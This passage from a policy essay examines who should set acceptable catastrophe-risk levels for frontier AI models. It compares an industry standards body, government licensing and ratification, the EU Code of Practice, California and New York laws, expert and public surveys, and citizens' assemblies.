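Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would fund the Standards Authority and presumably supply many of its experts, so it might struggle to refuse them anything important. FINRA guards against this by having more public governors than industry ones. Nguyen and her colleagues warn that public governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time, so a public majority helps only while those governors stay independent.

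Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to those developers writing them. The cost of testing could also keep competitors out. If testing one model costs $20 million, that is 0.1% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $200 million.

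Hassabis has a partial answer, since his rules would apply only to models above the frontier threshold, and any company could join by building one. A dangerous model is also just as dangerous when a small company makes it. But this does not resolve Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, and the authority would choose the benchmarks that later bring them under its rules. Its founders could then write tests that suit their own models. Government can cause the same resentment. Smaller developers were unhappy about the White House's unpublished testing framework, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

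The third worry is that a private body would make a law less likely, because legislators could say that the industry was already dealing with the problem. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group with much the same founders, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about risk by setting up a new organisation. The White House's preference for "industry-led standards" over a new regulator makes the worry reasonable. But private standards don't always prevent public ones. American states turned the boiler code into law, and the accord at least mentions doing the same with its own standards.

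### How each arrangement does on the tests of legitimacy

| Arrangement | Have the people at risk, or their representatives, authorised it? | Can outsiders examine and contest its decisions? | Who could stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority, as planned | No | Unclear without a published charter | Probably only the developer |
| Similar body under a public supervisor | Indirectly, and only Americans | Yes, if the supervisor publishes rules and hears appeals | The body, once its tests are compulsory |
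| White House accord | The president signed it, but Congress hasn't enacted it | Only as far as the companies publish their audits | The developer |
| Standing evaluators | No | Depends on what their contracts let them publish | The developer |
| Ball's licensed bodies | Indirectly, if a legislature passes the scheme | Depends on the terms of the licence | The developer, which could give up its certificate and release anyway |

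None of these proposals gives most people outside the United States a say. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments, which would help Britain and Japan but not Kenya. Kahn thinks that a strict American standard might spread anyway, as the FDA's decisions do when other countries' regulators rely on them. People in those countries might be safer, though they would still have no vote on how much risk they bear. Kahn also notes that a government could build a military model that never goes through the tests.

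None of them has a record of good results either. The companies' best reply to their critics is that a standard next year would produce better results than a law that never passes. Hassabis said in July that a standards body might be running in "months", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Even the EU's law took two years to become enforceable against frontier developers, and Congress hasn't passed one. In the meantime, models keep improving, and an outside body could be checking the companies' promises.

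By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the Standards Authority is an improvement if the only alternative is each company evaluating its own work. This defense is less persuasive about the future, since the new Congress may take up AI risk and the companies can influence what it does. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI itself has said safety frameworks should come "through democratic institutions".

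The reply also supports only a temporary arrangement. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety non-profit, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary body but asked for a precise plan for making it compulsory. The founders could write such a plan into the authority's charter, with a date by which they would accept a public supervisor or close the authority. They would give up little by doing this if they expect a law, and critics could tell whether the founders want one.

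## How could a government set, approve or ratify the level?

A public supervisor for the Standards Authority could check only that the authority kept its own rules, or it could decide how much risk the authority may tolerate. Governments that deal with developers directly have the same choice. They can make nearly the whole decision about risk themselves or leave nearly all of it to the company, as American state laws on frontier AI do.

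The arrangements below run from the one in which the state decides most to the one in which it decides least.

| Arrangement | Who has the last word before release? | What happens if officials do nothing? | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level: the law states how much risk is tolerable | The state on the level, but the company on each model unless someone inspects it | The company judges for itself whether its model complies | Dutch flood standards |
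| Licence: officials approve each model | The state | The model stays off the market | American medicines since 1962 |
| Ratification: the company proposes a level and officials accept or reject it | The state | The company has no valid level, so it can't release | British nuclear safety cases, in part |
| Objection: the company files its level and its reasons, and officials may step in | The state, if it acts in time | The release goes ahead | The EU's rules for general-purpose models |
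| Disclosure: the company publishes its policy | The company | The release goes ahead | California's Senate Bill 53 |
| Liability: a court may award damages after harm | The company, until someone sues | The release goes ahead | Ordinary American negligence law |

A government can combine these methods, for example by setting a risk level and licensing only the models that meet it, roughly as regulators do with nuclear reactors.

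AI regulators are short of staff, so it matters a great deal what the law allows when officials do nothing. If an agency can properly examine 10 models a year and companies want to release 30, a licensing system makes 20 models wait, while a right to object lets 20 go on sale unexamined. The agency has the same experts and the same idea of tolerable risk in both cases, but the public faces much more danger under the right to object and goes without much more benefit under licensing. A licensing law that treats 60 days of silence as consent works like a right to object, as the American rule for medicines did until 1962.

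### What a fixed level would have to say

A legislature that wanted to adopt Company B's limit of 1 in 100,000 would also have to define what the limit covers. Koessler and colleagues explain that a regulator has to settle this before choosing the number. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The Federal Aviation Administration later replaced them with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which left the total allowed risk about the same. An AI law that allowed 1 in 100,000 for each of ten dangers would allow about 1 in 10,000 overall.

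The law would also have to specify the period over which it limits harm. A 12-month period would suit a company's planning, but developing a biological weapon can take several years, so the limit might leave out the attack it was meant to prevent. The law would also have to specify where harm counts. Koessler and colleagues think this may have to be the whole world, since developers sell their services globally. Finally, it would have to specify which causes of harm count. For instance, a regulator might include deaths that criminals cause with a model's help but exclude harm to workers whose jobs the model replaces.

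A government would also have to choose the units for the level. Koessler and colleagues warn against expressing an increase in risk as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Each of these choices changes how much danger the law permits. A company could therefore accept a strict-looking number in public while lobbying over the definitions.

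### The case for regulators, and for waiting

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds", their term for stated risk tolerances. They argue for this briefly. Most of the harm from a frontier model would fall on people outside the company, and a regulator has more standing than the company to speak for those people and less reason to neglect them. If no regulator sets a limit, Koessler and colleagues would still prefer that companies set one.

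They argue more fully for having a limit at all. A company that has already built a model has strong reasons to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, and a limit chosen in advance makes that harder. A limit also lets officials compare different dangers. If biological and cyber risks both have to stay below the same number of expected deaths, the company will spend more on whichever is further above it. And the regulator doesn't have to prescribe safeguards, which might be out of date within months, because the company can meet the limit however it likes.

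But they also tell companies not to rely on such limits yet. AI has produced few serious accidents to learn from, and estimates of rare disasters are poor even in older industries. Developers know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence about terrorist groups and weak points in infrastructure, so neither can make a good estimate alone.

So they recommend using the risk limit indirectly, much as the NRC uses its safety goals. The limit would help a company choose its capability thresholds, and the company would then base its decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities.

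Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 20 people a year would try to make a certain pathogen with a chatbot's help, and that each success would have a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a catastrophe. Keeping the yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 100,000 would then require each person's chance of success to stay below 1 in 20,000. The company would work out how much help would raise a novice's chance of success to that level, and set its capability threshold somewhere below that amount of help.

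Nobody can yet do this well. If a company ran a trial with 300 novices and all of them failed, it could conclude with reasonable confidence only that a novice's chance of success was under about 1%, which is 200 times the figure it needs. It would have to test something easier to observe, such as whether novices can complete one step in the laboratory, and rely on judgement for the rest.

Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions without dictating them. A company might keep a capability threshold even if its own estimates suggest the threshold is too loose, because it distrusts the estimates or thinks the model's benefits are large enough. This is sensible when the estimates are unreliable, but it leaves the company much of the discretion that the limit was supposed to remove.

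They mention a way around this that suits a government better than a company. A developer that crosses a limit could have to notify a regulator, which might have a veto or have to give permission. An estimate too rough to decide whether a model may go on sale might still be good enough to decide when the developer has to go to the regulator.

### Letting the company propose

Ratification appeals to people who think regulators lack expertise, because the company has to propose a level and explain how it would know if a model exceeded it, while officials only have to judge the proposal.

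The danger in approving or ratifying a company's proposed level is that the regulator starts from the company's number. If Company A proposes 1 in 1,000 and Company B proposes 1 in 100,000, a regulator that reviews each file separately might find both well argued and approve both. The state would then have endorsed a hundredfold difference in the risk two companies may impose on the same people. Ratification therefore needs a common ceiling, or at least a duty on the regulator to explain why it treated two companies differently. With a ceiling, ratification is close to a fixed level that companies may choose to make stricter for themselves.

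*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a related proposal. Researchers and civil society would assess how severe the harms could be, regulators would specify how much harm society accepts, and developers would have to show with safety cases that their models stay within that level. The paper draws on consultations with people from industry, government and universities.

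Raman and colleagues argue that companies can't fill the regulators' role, because attitudes to risk differ so much between sectors, institutions and countries. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be a catastrophe in a poor one. They ask for "good, not perfect" limits that err on the side of safety, and suggest acting when a model substantially increases a danger instead of waiting until the increase is severe.

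The paper's recommended threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is a model that is substantially more useful to an attacker than sources such as internet archives and technical manuals. This is a capability threshold and doesn't include a probability. Where the paper shows what a numerical limit might look like, it leaves the figures as *x*% and *y*%. This is understandable because the paper argues that regulators should fill them in, but it means that the paper makes a better case for letting regulators choose the limits than for any particular limit.

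### Europe: justify, notify and go ahead

The EU has the most demanding rules now in force for frontier developers, and they let companies take the first step in setting the level of risk. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits each company that signs to a framework for keeping the "systemic risks" from its models, roughly the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, acceptable. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, hosts a copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, which sets out how a company does that.

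For each risk, the company defines tiers, which must be measurable and based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justifies why this keeps the risk acceptable. It must add a safety margin for problems such as weak tests and safeguards that users get around. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

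Those are real duties, and the justification is more than American law requires. But the chapter does not define "acceptable". A company may estimate its risk as a probability, or as a word such as "moderate". It must tell the EU's AI Office whether governments influenced its decision to proceed, but it can answer that they did not without breaching the commitments.

The timetable leaves the office little chance to object before a release. A company must finalise its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, and then has five working days to send it to the office. So the office may get a company's first framework only a week before the model is released. The report on the model is due by the day of release. The company can send the full version up to 15 working days late if the office thinks it is acting in good faith, but it must immediately supply its reasons for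 proceeding.

The Commission could still reject the company's level, although the chapter's commitments include no step at which anyone approves it. The Code says that following it isn't conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the AI Act, the law behind it. The office could therefore accept that a company had done everything in the Code and still find that it hadn't dealt properly with a systemic risk. It would have to use the legal powers described earlier, after reading the file and probably after the model had gone on sale. The Act also gives no number for the level, so the argument would be about whether the company's reasoning was adequate.

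Signing the Code of Practice is optional. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company may show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act.

One clause in the Code shows how a public rule can adopt the industry's habit of measuring itself against rivals. It exempts a company from the security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief has little reason to steal a model weaker than one available for free. But it also means that whoever publishes the most capable open model determines which other models the Code requires companies to protect.

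The independent experts who chaired the drafting expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under these rules. If they were right, an office with enough staff could read every framework closely. The experts also asked the office to keep publishing guidance on how to comply, and wanted the chapter reviewed about every two years. The Commission could use the guidance or the reviews to say what level of risk it considers acceptable, so companies would know before a release what it was likely to object to.

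### California and New York: publish and carry on

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sets the severity part of a risk level. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law leaves each company to decide, through its own thresholds, how likely such an incident may be.

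A large developer must publish its framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It must also send the office summaries of the risks from using its models internally, so the office learns more than the public does. The office has no power to approve or refuse a model. If Company C writes that it will keep catastrophic risk "acceptable" and does what its framework says, the attorney general has little basis to sue unless C misleads the public about the danger.

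In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a first version of the RAISE Act that banned large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or of causing at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the ban and leaves companies to decide how much risk to accept. It largely follows California's law, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of California's usual 15 days, and it sets up an office in New York's financial regulator to oversee developers.

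### A ban on unreasonable risk

California's legislature had also passed a ban, Senate Bill 1047, in August 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that cost more than $100 million to train if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were being used in dangerous settings.

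The bill is hard to place among the arrangements in the table. The state would have set the level, but in words rather than as a number. The developer would have judged first whether its risk was unreasonable, and the release would have gone ahead unless someone stopped it. The attorney general could then have sued, in some cases before anyone was hurt. So a judge or jury would have made the final decision on what "unreasonable" meant, with the help of annual guidance from a state agency.

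Developers complained that they couldn't know in advance how a court would rule, which is a fair complaint about any standard of reasonableness, including those that apply to doctors and drivers. But the vagueness would also have let a court weigh the cost of another safeguard against the deaths it might prevent, without first agreeing on a probability that nobody can estimate. If Company A had defended a release that carried 100 expected deaths a year, it would have had to show why a stranger should find that reasonable. Showing that its own policy permitted the release would not have been enough.

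What courts do badly is settle the question early. The first ruling might have come years after the first risky release.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing system for advanced AI in 2023, and in September 2025 they introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that don't. It sets no pass mark. A company could still release a model that did badly, though officials would know about the danger. Officials would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent rules, possibly including licences. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

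### What experts say they want

Two surveys asked specialists who should set thresholds. For the first, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 people in 2024, and 166 responded. Most invitations went to an expert network that advises the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and about 127 answered the questions about who should decide.

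| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The survey statement that the experts disliked most described the arrangement that now exists in America, and adding a promise that governments would eventually take over hardly improved their view. They were also mildly against leaving the matter to governments. On average, they were almost exactly neutral on joint decisions. The survey's example was governments setting outer bounds and companies choosing their own thresholds within them, which is close to ratification with a ceiling. This statement wasn't among the five that divided the experts most, so the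 average probably reflects many lukewarm answers more than two opposing camps.

The experts surveyed clearly favoured a panel, but the survey didn't cover the hardest question, which is who decides if the companies on the panel want one level and the affected people want another. A government that consulted a panel and then made the decision itself would satisfy Koessler and colleagues, and might satisfy many of these experts too.

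The survey's respondents agreed strongly that conflicts of interest could distort the setting of thresholds (1.54), that companies might play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44), and that governments should be able to enforce thresholds (1.46). They were neutral (0.00) on whether crossing a risk limit should automatically block a release, mainly because they thought risk estimates were unreliable. That fits the advice from Koessler and colleagues, but it isn't independent support, because Jonas Schuett worked on both studies and the survey drew on the earlier paper.

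Schuett and colleagues also ran an open consultation on the OECD's website, and 45 people responded. Twelve stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation. Five wanted licensing or certification for systems that cross a threshold, and 13 wanted accountability and liability requirements.

The results are suggestive at best. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, and it used "thresholds" to cover limits on computing power and capabilities as well as on risk. An expert who opposes companies setting one kind might accept them setting another. About a fifth of the participants came from the private sector, and they were much less supportive than the others of telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

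The second survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Risto Uuk and others, asked experts how well various measures would reduce different kinds of risk. Between 62% and 87%, for example, thought independent audits before release would reduce risk, depending on the risk. Raman and colleagues use the survey's figures to write that 51% to 78% of experts agreed on the need for third parties to set intolerable-risk thresholds. Those figures very likely show how many experts expected such thresholds to help, again depending on the risk. Believing that a measure would help is weaker than believing it is needed, and "third parties" needn't mean governments.

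Raman and colleagues add that almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment when a model crosses such a threshold. If that is right, the obstacles to a binding limit are agreeing on it and measuring whether a model exceeds it.

### False precision

A model can appear to meet a legal risk limit even when the estimate of its risk is too uncertain to show that it does. For example, the limit might be 1 in 10,000 a year, and a company's best estimate for its new model might be 1 in 50,000. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the true risk might be anywhere from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 5,000, and the top of that range is twice the limit.

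A government could require the company to meet the limit at the pessimistic end of its estimated range. Raman and colleagues suggest this as one option for trials that measure how much a model helps people, and would ask for a larger trial if the range of results overlaps the threshold. The company in the example would fail, which would give it a reason to pay for better evidence that it lacks when only its best guess counts. But it would also have a reason to claim more certainty than it has.

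Koessler and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require the company to break a disaster into steps and have different people estimate each one. For a biological attack, one assessor would estimate the chance that somebody comes up with an idea, another the chance of acquiring the material, and others the chances of growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. No assessor would then know whether an answer would keep the product off the market. But small biases would multiply, so if five assessors each gave half the true figure, the combined estimate would be 32 times too low. Koessler and colleagues admit that the regulator would still need people able to make their own estimates.

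False precision is a good reason not to let a single estimate decide automatically, but it doesn't justify leaving the level of risk unstated. The company's decision to release implies a level anyway, and leaving it unstated doesn't make it more accurate.

### Pressure for a loose level

A government might choose a worse level than the companies would, because it wants tax revenue and a lead over rival states, and because it hears from the companies far more often than from the people who might die. The history of the American bills gives this objection some support. Legislators in California and New York each voted for a ban on unreasonable risk, large technology companies lobbied against the bills, and each governor then got rid of the ban. Both governors may have acted in good faith, and a ban that vague may have been a mistake, but in both states the companies' pressure was against it.

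A loose legal level could also cause harm that wouldn't occur without one. Company B now tolerates a risk of 1 in 100,000. If Congress announced that 1 in 1,000 was acceptable, B's investors might ask why it was paying for precautions that the law didn't require. If the federal law also overrode stricter state laws, the public would lose their protection too.

This is a reason for a legislature to write the rule carefully. It could let an agency tighten the level on its own but require a vote to relax it. It could also state plainly that the level is a minimum standard, which states and companies may make stricter. Neither provision would stop a determined government from choosing badly. But the government would have to do so in public, where opponents could campaign against it, whereas a company can loosen an unstated tolerance without telling anyone.

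### Approval as a shield

Developers would like official approval to protect them from lawsuits, as it largely does for makers of medical devices. But approval doesn't have to give that protection. The US Supreme Court protected the makers of approved devices in 2008, but a year later it let a musician keep the damages she had won from a drug company after an injection led to the loss of her arm, even though the FDA had approved the drug and its label. The rulings differed mostly because Congress's law on devices expressly overrode certain state rules, while its law on drugs had no similar clause.

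A legislature can decide how much an approval protects a company from lawsuits. American courts usually treat compliance with a regulation as evidence that a company was careful, but not as a complete defence. Similarly, the European Code says that following it doesn't prove compliance with the Act. An AI law could likewise say that approval is not a complete defence in a lawsuit. Companies would then have less reason to support the law, and a legislator who needs their support may be tempted to offer them more protection in exchange. Whether that trade is worth making should depend on how strict the level is, so it would be unwise to grant the protection before anyone has set the level.

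### One state deciding for others

A national limit can leave foreign deaths out of the calculation. The release in the earlier example has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 100,000 people. If those deaths were spread evenly around the world, about 4,000 would be American. An American regulator that counted only American deaths would calculate 0.4 expected deaths a year, rather than the 10 expected worldwide, so the same model would look 25 times safer. American regulators could avoid this by counting deaths in every country, as Koessler and colleagues' advice on territory implies.

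That would protect people abroad without asking them. The experts in the Schuett survey wanted thresholds that countries agree on (1.14). Raman and colleagues' point about rich and poor countries shows why agreement would be hard, since countries that disagree about which losses they could survive will also disagree about how much risk to take.

A government's control over the level also depends on whether the harm can cross borders. If a model mainly endangers the people who use it, each country can protect its own people by keeping the model out, and a large market with strict rules may even persuade the company to make a safer version for everyone. Keeping out a model that could help someone start a pandemic protects a country much less, because the pandemic could spread from any country that allowed the release. The most permissive government with a frontier developer therefore sets the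 level for the rest. At present that is the United States, where federal law sets no level.

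## How could the public have a say in the level?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has said that the public should help decide how much risk from frontier AI is acceptable. At the end of a report on how those companies set their thresholds, the Forum says that developers can be open about their own choices, but that the "ultimate determination" requires "inclusive public discourse", input from many kinds of people and suitable governance structures. It lists this question among the areas in which developers are already advancing work.

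None of the forum's members appears to have asked a cross-section of the public how likely a catastrophe can be before a company must hold back a model. Some of the companies have asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave, and pollsters have asked whether the government should regulate AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned their Standards Authority among themselves.

### What the pollsters asked

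Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of American adults polled favoured requiring companies that develop AI to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were against it. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, a Korean news report.

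This is good evidence that Americans want a check from outside the company, because most people said yes even though the question's wording included a downside. But the wording didn't specify who would write the standards or how strict they would be, so someone content with Company A's limit of 1 in 1,000 and someone who wants to ban frontier AI could both have answered yes.

A Wall Street Journal poll from the same autumn found that 57% wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards exist. Both figures come from *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), which doesn't give the sample, dates or exact wording. If the pollsters asked about AI development and data centres in one question, the 63% would be hard to interpret, since many people dislike data centres for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. In the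 Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed a new data centre in their own area.

Americans agree much less about who should be in charge. When Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 to pick one overseer for AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). In May 2026 it asked 1,002 voters about each body separately, and 54% thought the industry should have a great deal of responsibility, while 51% thought the federal government should (*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

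A company could cite those polls as a mandate, though a weak one. But "responsibility" can also mean that the industry should repair the harm it causes, even if someone else sets the limit. Respondents to other polls favour the government. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

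The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, polled Americans on something close to a licence. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% backed safety rules combined with approval from a government board before release, while 7% preferred no regulation of developers. Even this question didn't specify how much risk the board should allow.

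### Why nobody has a public number

None of these polls asked people for the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept, and there may be no published survey that does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead calculates the probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for the faster growth that AI might bring. The result depends on how much the planner values growth and dreads extinction, so someone has to assume the values that a survey would try to discover.

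Asking people directly is hard because their answers about small probabilities change with the form of the question. In spring 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction, using a verbal scale. It estimated that 66% of the public thought this "not at all likely". In June it asked 2,407 people for the percentage chance of this happening by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the average 26%, while the most common answer was about 1%.

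Public opinion probably didn't shift that much in two months. Respondents' worry about AI in their daily lives hardly changed. A person can call a 5% chance "not at all likely" without contradicting herself, and people who have no figure in mind may choose a round number that feels cautious. The June survey was also about a public statement that called extinction from AI a global priority, which may have pushed the answers up. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, similarly objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses that threat.

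A survey's answer scale can leave out the relevant answers. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) used a slider from 0% to 100% in steps of 1%. Someone who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to choose either zero or 1%, ten times their estimate. If a pollster used that slider to ask how much risk people would tolerate, nobody could choose Company A's limit or Company B's.

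Experts are no more consistent than the public when they estimate the risk of extinction from AI. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers gave AI specialists one of three versions of the question. The median was 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by future AI advances, but 10% when the question named one cause, humanity's inability to control AI. A single cause can't be more likely than all the causes together, but each group saw only its own version. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to an event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the broader question by choosing a range, and the median choice was 40–60%. The paper's explanations for the higher figure include who attends such events, an added word in the question, the use of ranges and the two years that had passed.

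If the pollster's choice of format can change the answer from "not at all likely" to 15%, a legislature shouldn't copy a number from one survey into law. A better survey might describe Company A's and Company B's limits side by side, with the benefits the public would give up under the stricter one, and ask which people prefer. It could also express the same limits as expected deaths for half the sample, which would at least show whether the preference is stable.

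### What the companies asked in 2023 and afterwards

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic decisions about AI. It suggested questions such as how a model should represent disputed views, and whether it should by default reflect the median person in the world or in the user's country. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a post on Henry Farrell's blog Programmable Mutter, quotes OpenAI's statement that the experiments were not "(at least for now) intended to be binding". Farrell, a political scientist, found the questions "too anodyne".

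Anthropic ran its own experiment that year with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a "constitution", a list of principles used in training. It then trained a small model on this list and compared it with one trained on principles its staff had written. The two lists overlapped by about half, and the public's list put more weight on impartiality.

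The exercises had modest effects. In March 2024 Anthropic said it had, as a result, added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution of its commercial models. OpenAI set up a team to continue the work. In 2025 the company compared its written rules for model behaviour with the views of about 1,000 people from several countries and changed some of the rules.

All of this concerned how a model should behave. Even if the participants had agreed unanimously that a chatbot must never help anyone make a biological weapon, the company would still have to decide whether to release a model that refuses 999 such requests in 1,000 and answers the other one. That is the decision about risk, and neither company put it to the participants. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) proposes a scale for how much of a decision an organisation hands to a democratic process.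 OpenAI and Anthropic would score low on any such scale, since they chose the questions and kept the right to ignore the answers.

### From opinions to a limit

A government that wanted the public's considered view on how much risk is acceptable could choose from at least three procedures, which differ most in who produces the number.

**A citizens' assembly** is a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery. A parliament might write to 20,000 random households and pick 100 volunteers who together match the country by age, sex, region and education. Over several weekends, the members would hear from developers, safety researchers and critics, question them, and argue in small groups. At the end, each member would write down the highest yearly chance they would accept of an AI disaster that kills 100,000 people.

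The organisers would then have to combine 100 answers, and the result depends heavily on the method. Suppose 20 members would accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,000, 25 would accept up to 1 in 10,000, 35 would accept up to 1 in 100,000, and 20 would accept no risk. The 20 members with the highest limit raise the average to about 1 in 4,400, which the other 80 would reject. If the organisers instead chose the highest of these limits that a majority could accept, they would get 1 in 100,000, which is acceptable to 80 members.

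The assembly would send its limit to parliament, which could enact it or give reasons for refusing. Ireland's assembly on abortion began work in late 2016, voted the following April, and led to a referendum in May 2018, about a year and a half after it began. A simpler process can be quicker. In 2024 Taiwan's government sent invitations to random people by text message, and about 450 of them spent a day online discussing fraudulent advertisements. Parliament passed a law on the subject within months. Audrey Tang, the minister behind the exercise, now advocates public deliberation about AI and discusses assemblies in an interview (Frazier 2026) in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*.

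**A notice-and-comment rule** begins as a draft that an American agency publishes with its reasons. Anyone may send comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency has to respond to the significant ones when it issues the final rule, and a court can strike the rule down if the reasoning is arbitrary. If an agency proposed a risk level of 1 in 10,000, commenters could attack its estimate of the benefits or show that it had left out foreign deaths, and the agency would have to answer them. But it wouldn't have to follow the majority of commenters, and the public would mostly be correcting a number that officials had picked.

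The public comment period is short, but the whole rulemaking process can take years. The 16 major rules that the Government Accountability Office reviewed in 2009 took about four years on average. Congress would also have to pass a law first, because no federal agency has the power to limit catastrophic risk from AI.

**A public inquiry** puts one person or a small panel in charge, often a judge or senior lawyer. The minister sets the questions, interested parties submit evidence, and their lawyers cross-examine one another's experts. The chair then recommends a level, or recommends that someone else set one, and the minister decides. The main strength of an inquiry is cross-examination, because a developer would have to defend its risk estimate in public under hostile questioning. But inquiries are slow, and the regulator's figures came out five years after the Sizewell inquiry opened.

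A legislature could shorten the wait by enacting a cautious temporary limit while an assembly or inquiry worked on a lasting one. The companies would then have a reason to help the process finish.

### Austin's three requirements

A week after Altman's remark about accepting bad things, Mackenzie Austin wrote that the vast majority of people wouldn't make that trade. The polls she cites don't quite establish this, because people can support independent standards and still tolerate a good many hacks and scams. Her stronger objection is that a few executives and officials decide in private meetings, and that nobody voted on what they agreed.

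Austin argues that any structure for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. An assembly chosen by lottery is more representative than a comment process, which attracts people with time, money or lawyers. The comment process is more accountable, because the agency has to give reasons that a court can review, whereas nobody can vote out assembly members. An inquiry led by one judge is transparent but not representative. A government could meet all three requirements by letting an assembly recommend the limit and making an agency adopt it through a published rule.

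### Do people know enough?

Critics of public input doubt that ordinary people can judge catastrophic risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes three obstacles: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. In the paper's test of messages about AI on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective at moving people to act in every demographic group, while harm to jobs and children was the most effective.

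But that study was about which messages mobilise people, and people who are hard to mobilise may still be able to weigh a risk. Its finding that the public is indifferent is also out of date. By September 2026, 73% of people in the Quinnipiac poll were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. This figure also depends on wording. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, only 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction from AI (ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026)).

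The objection is strong against setting a level by poll, since respondents get seconds to consider an unfamiliar number. It is weaker against an assembly, whose members have weeks and can ask for explanations. Experts would still estimate the danger, and the members would decide how much of it to accept.

### Who shapes the answer?

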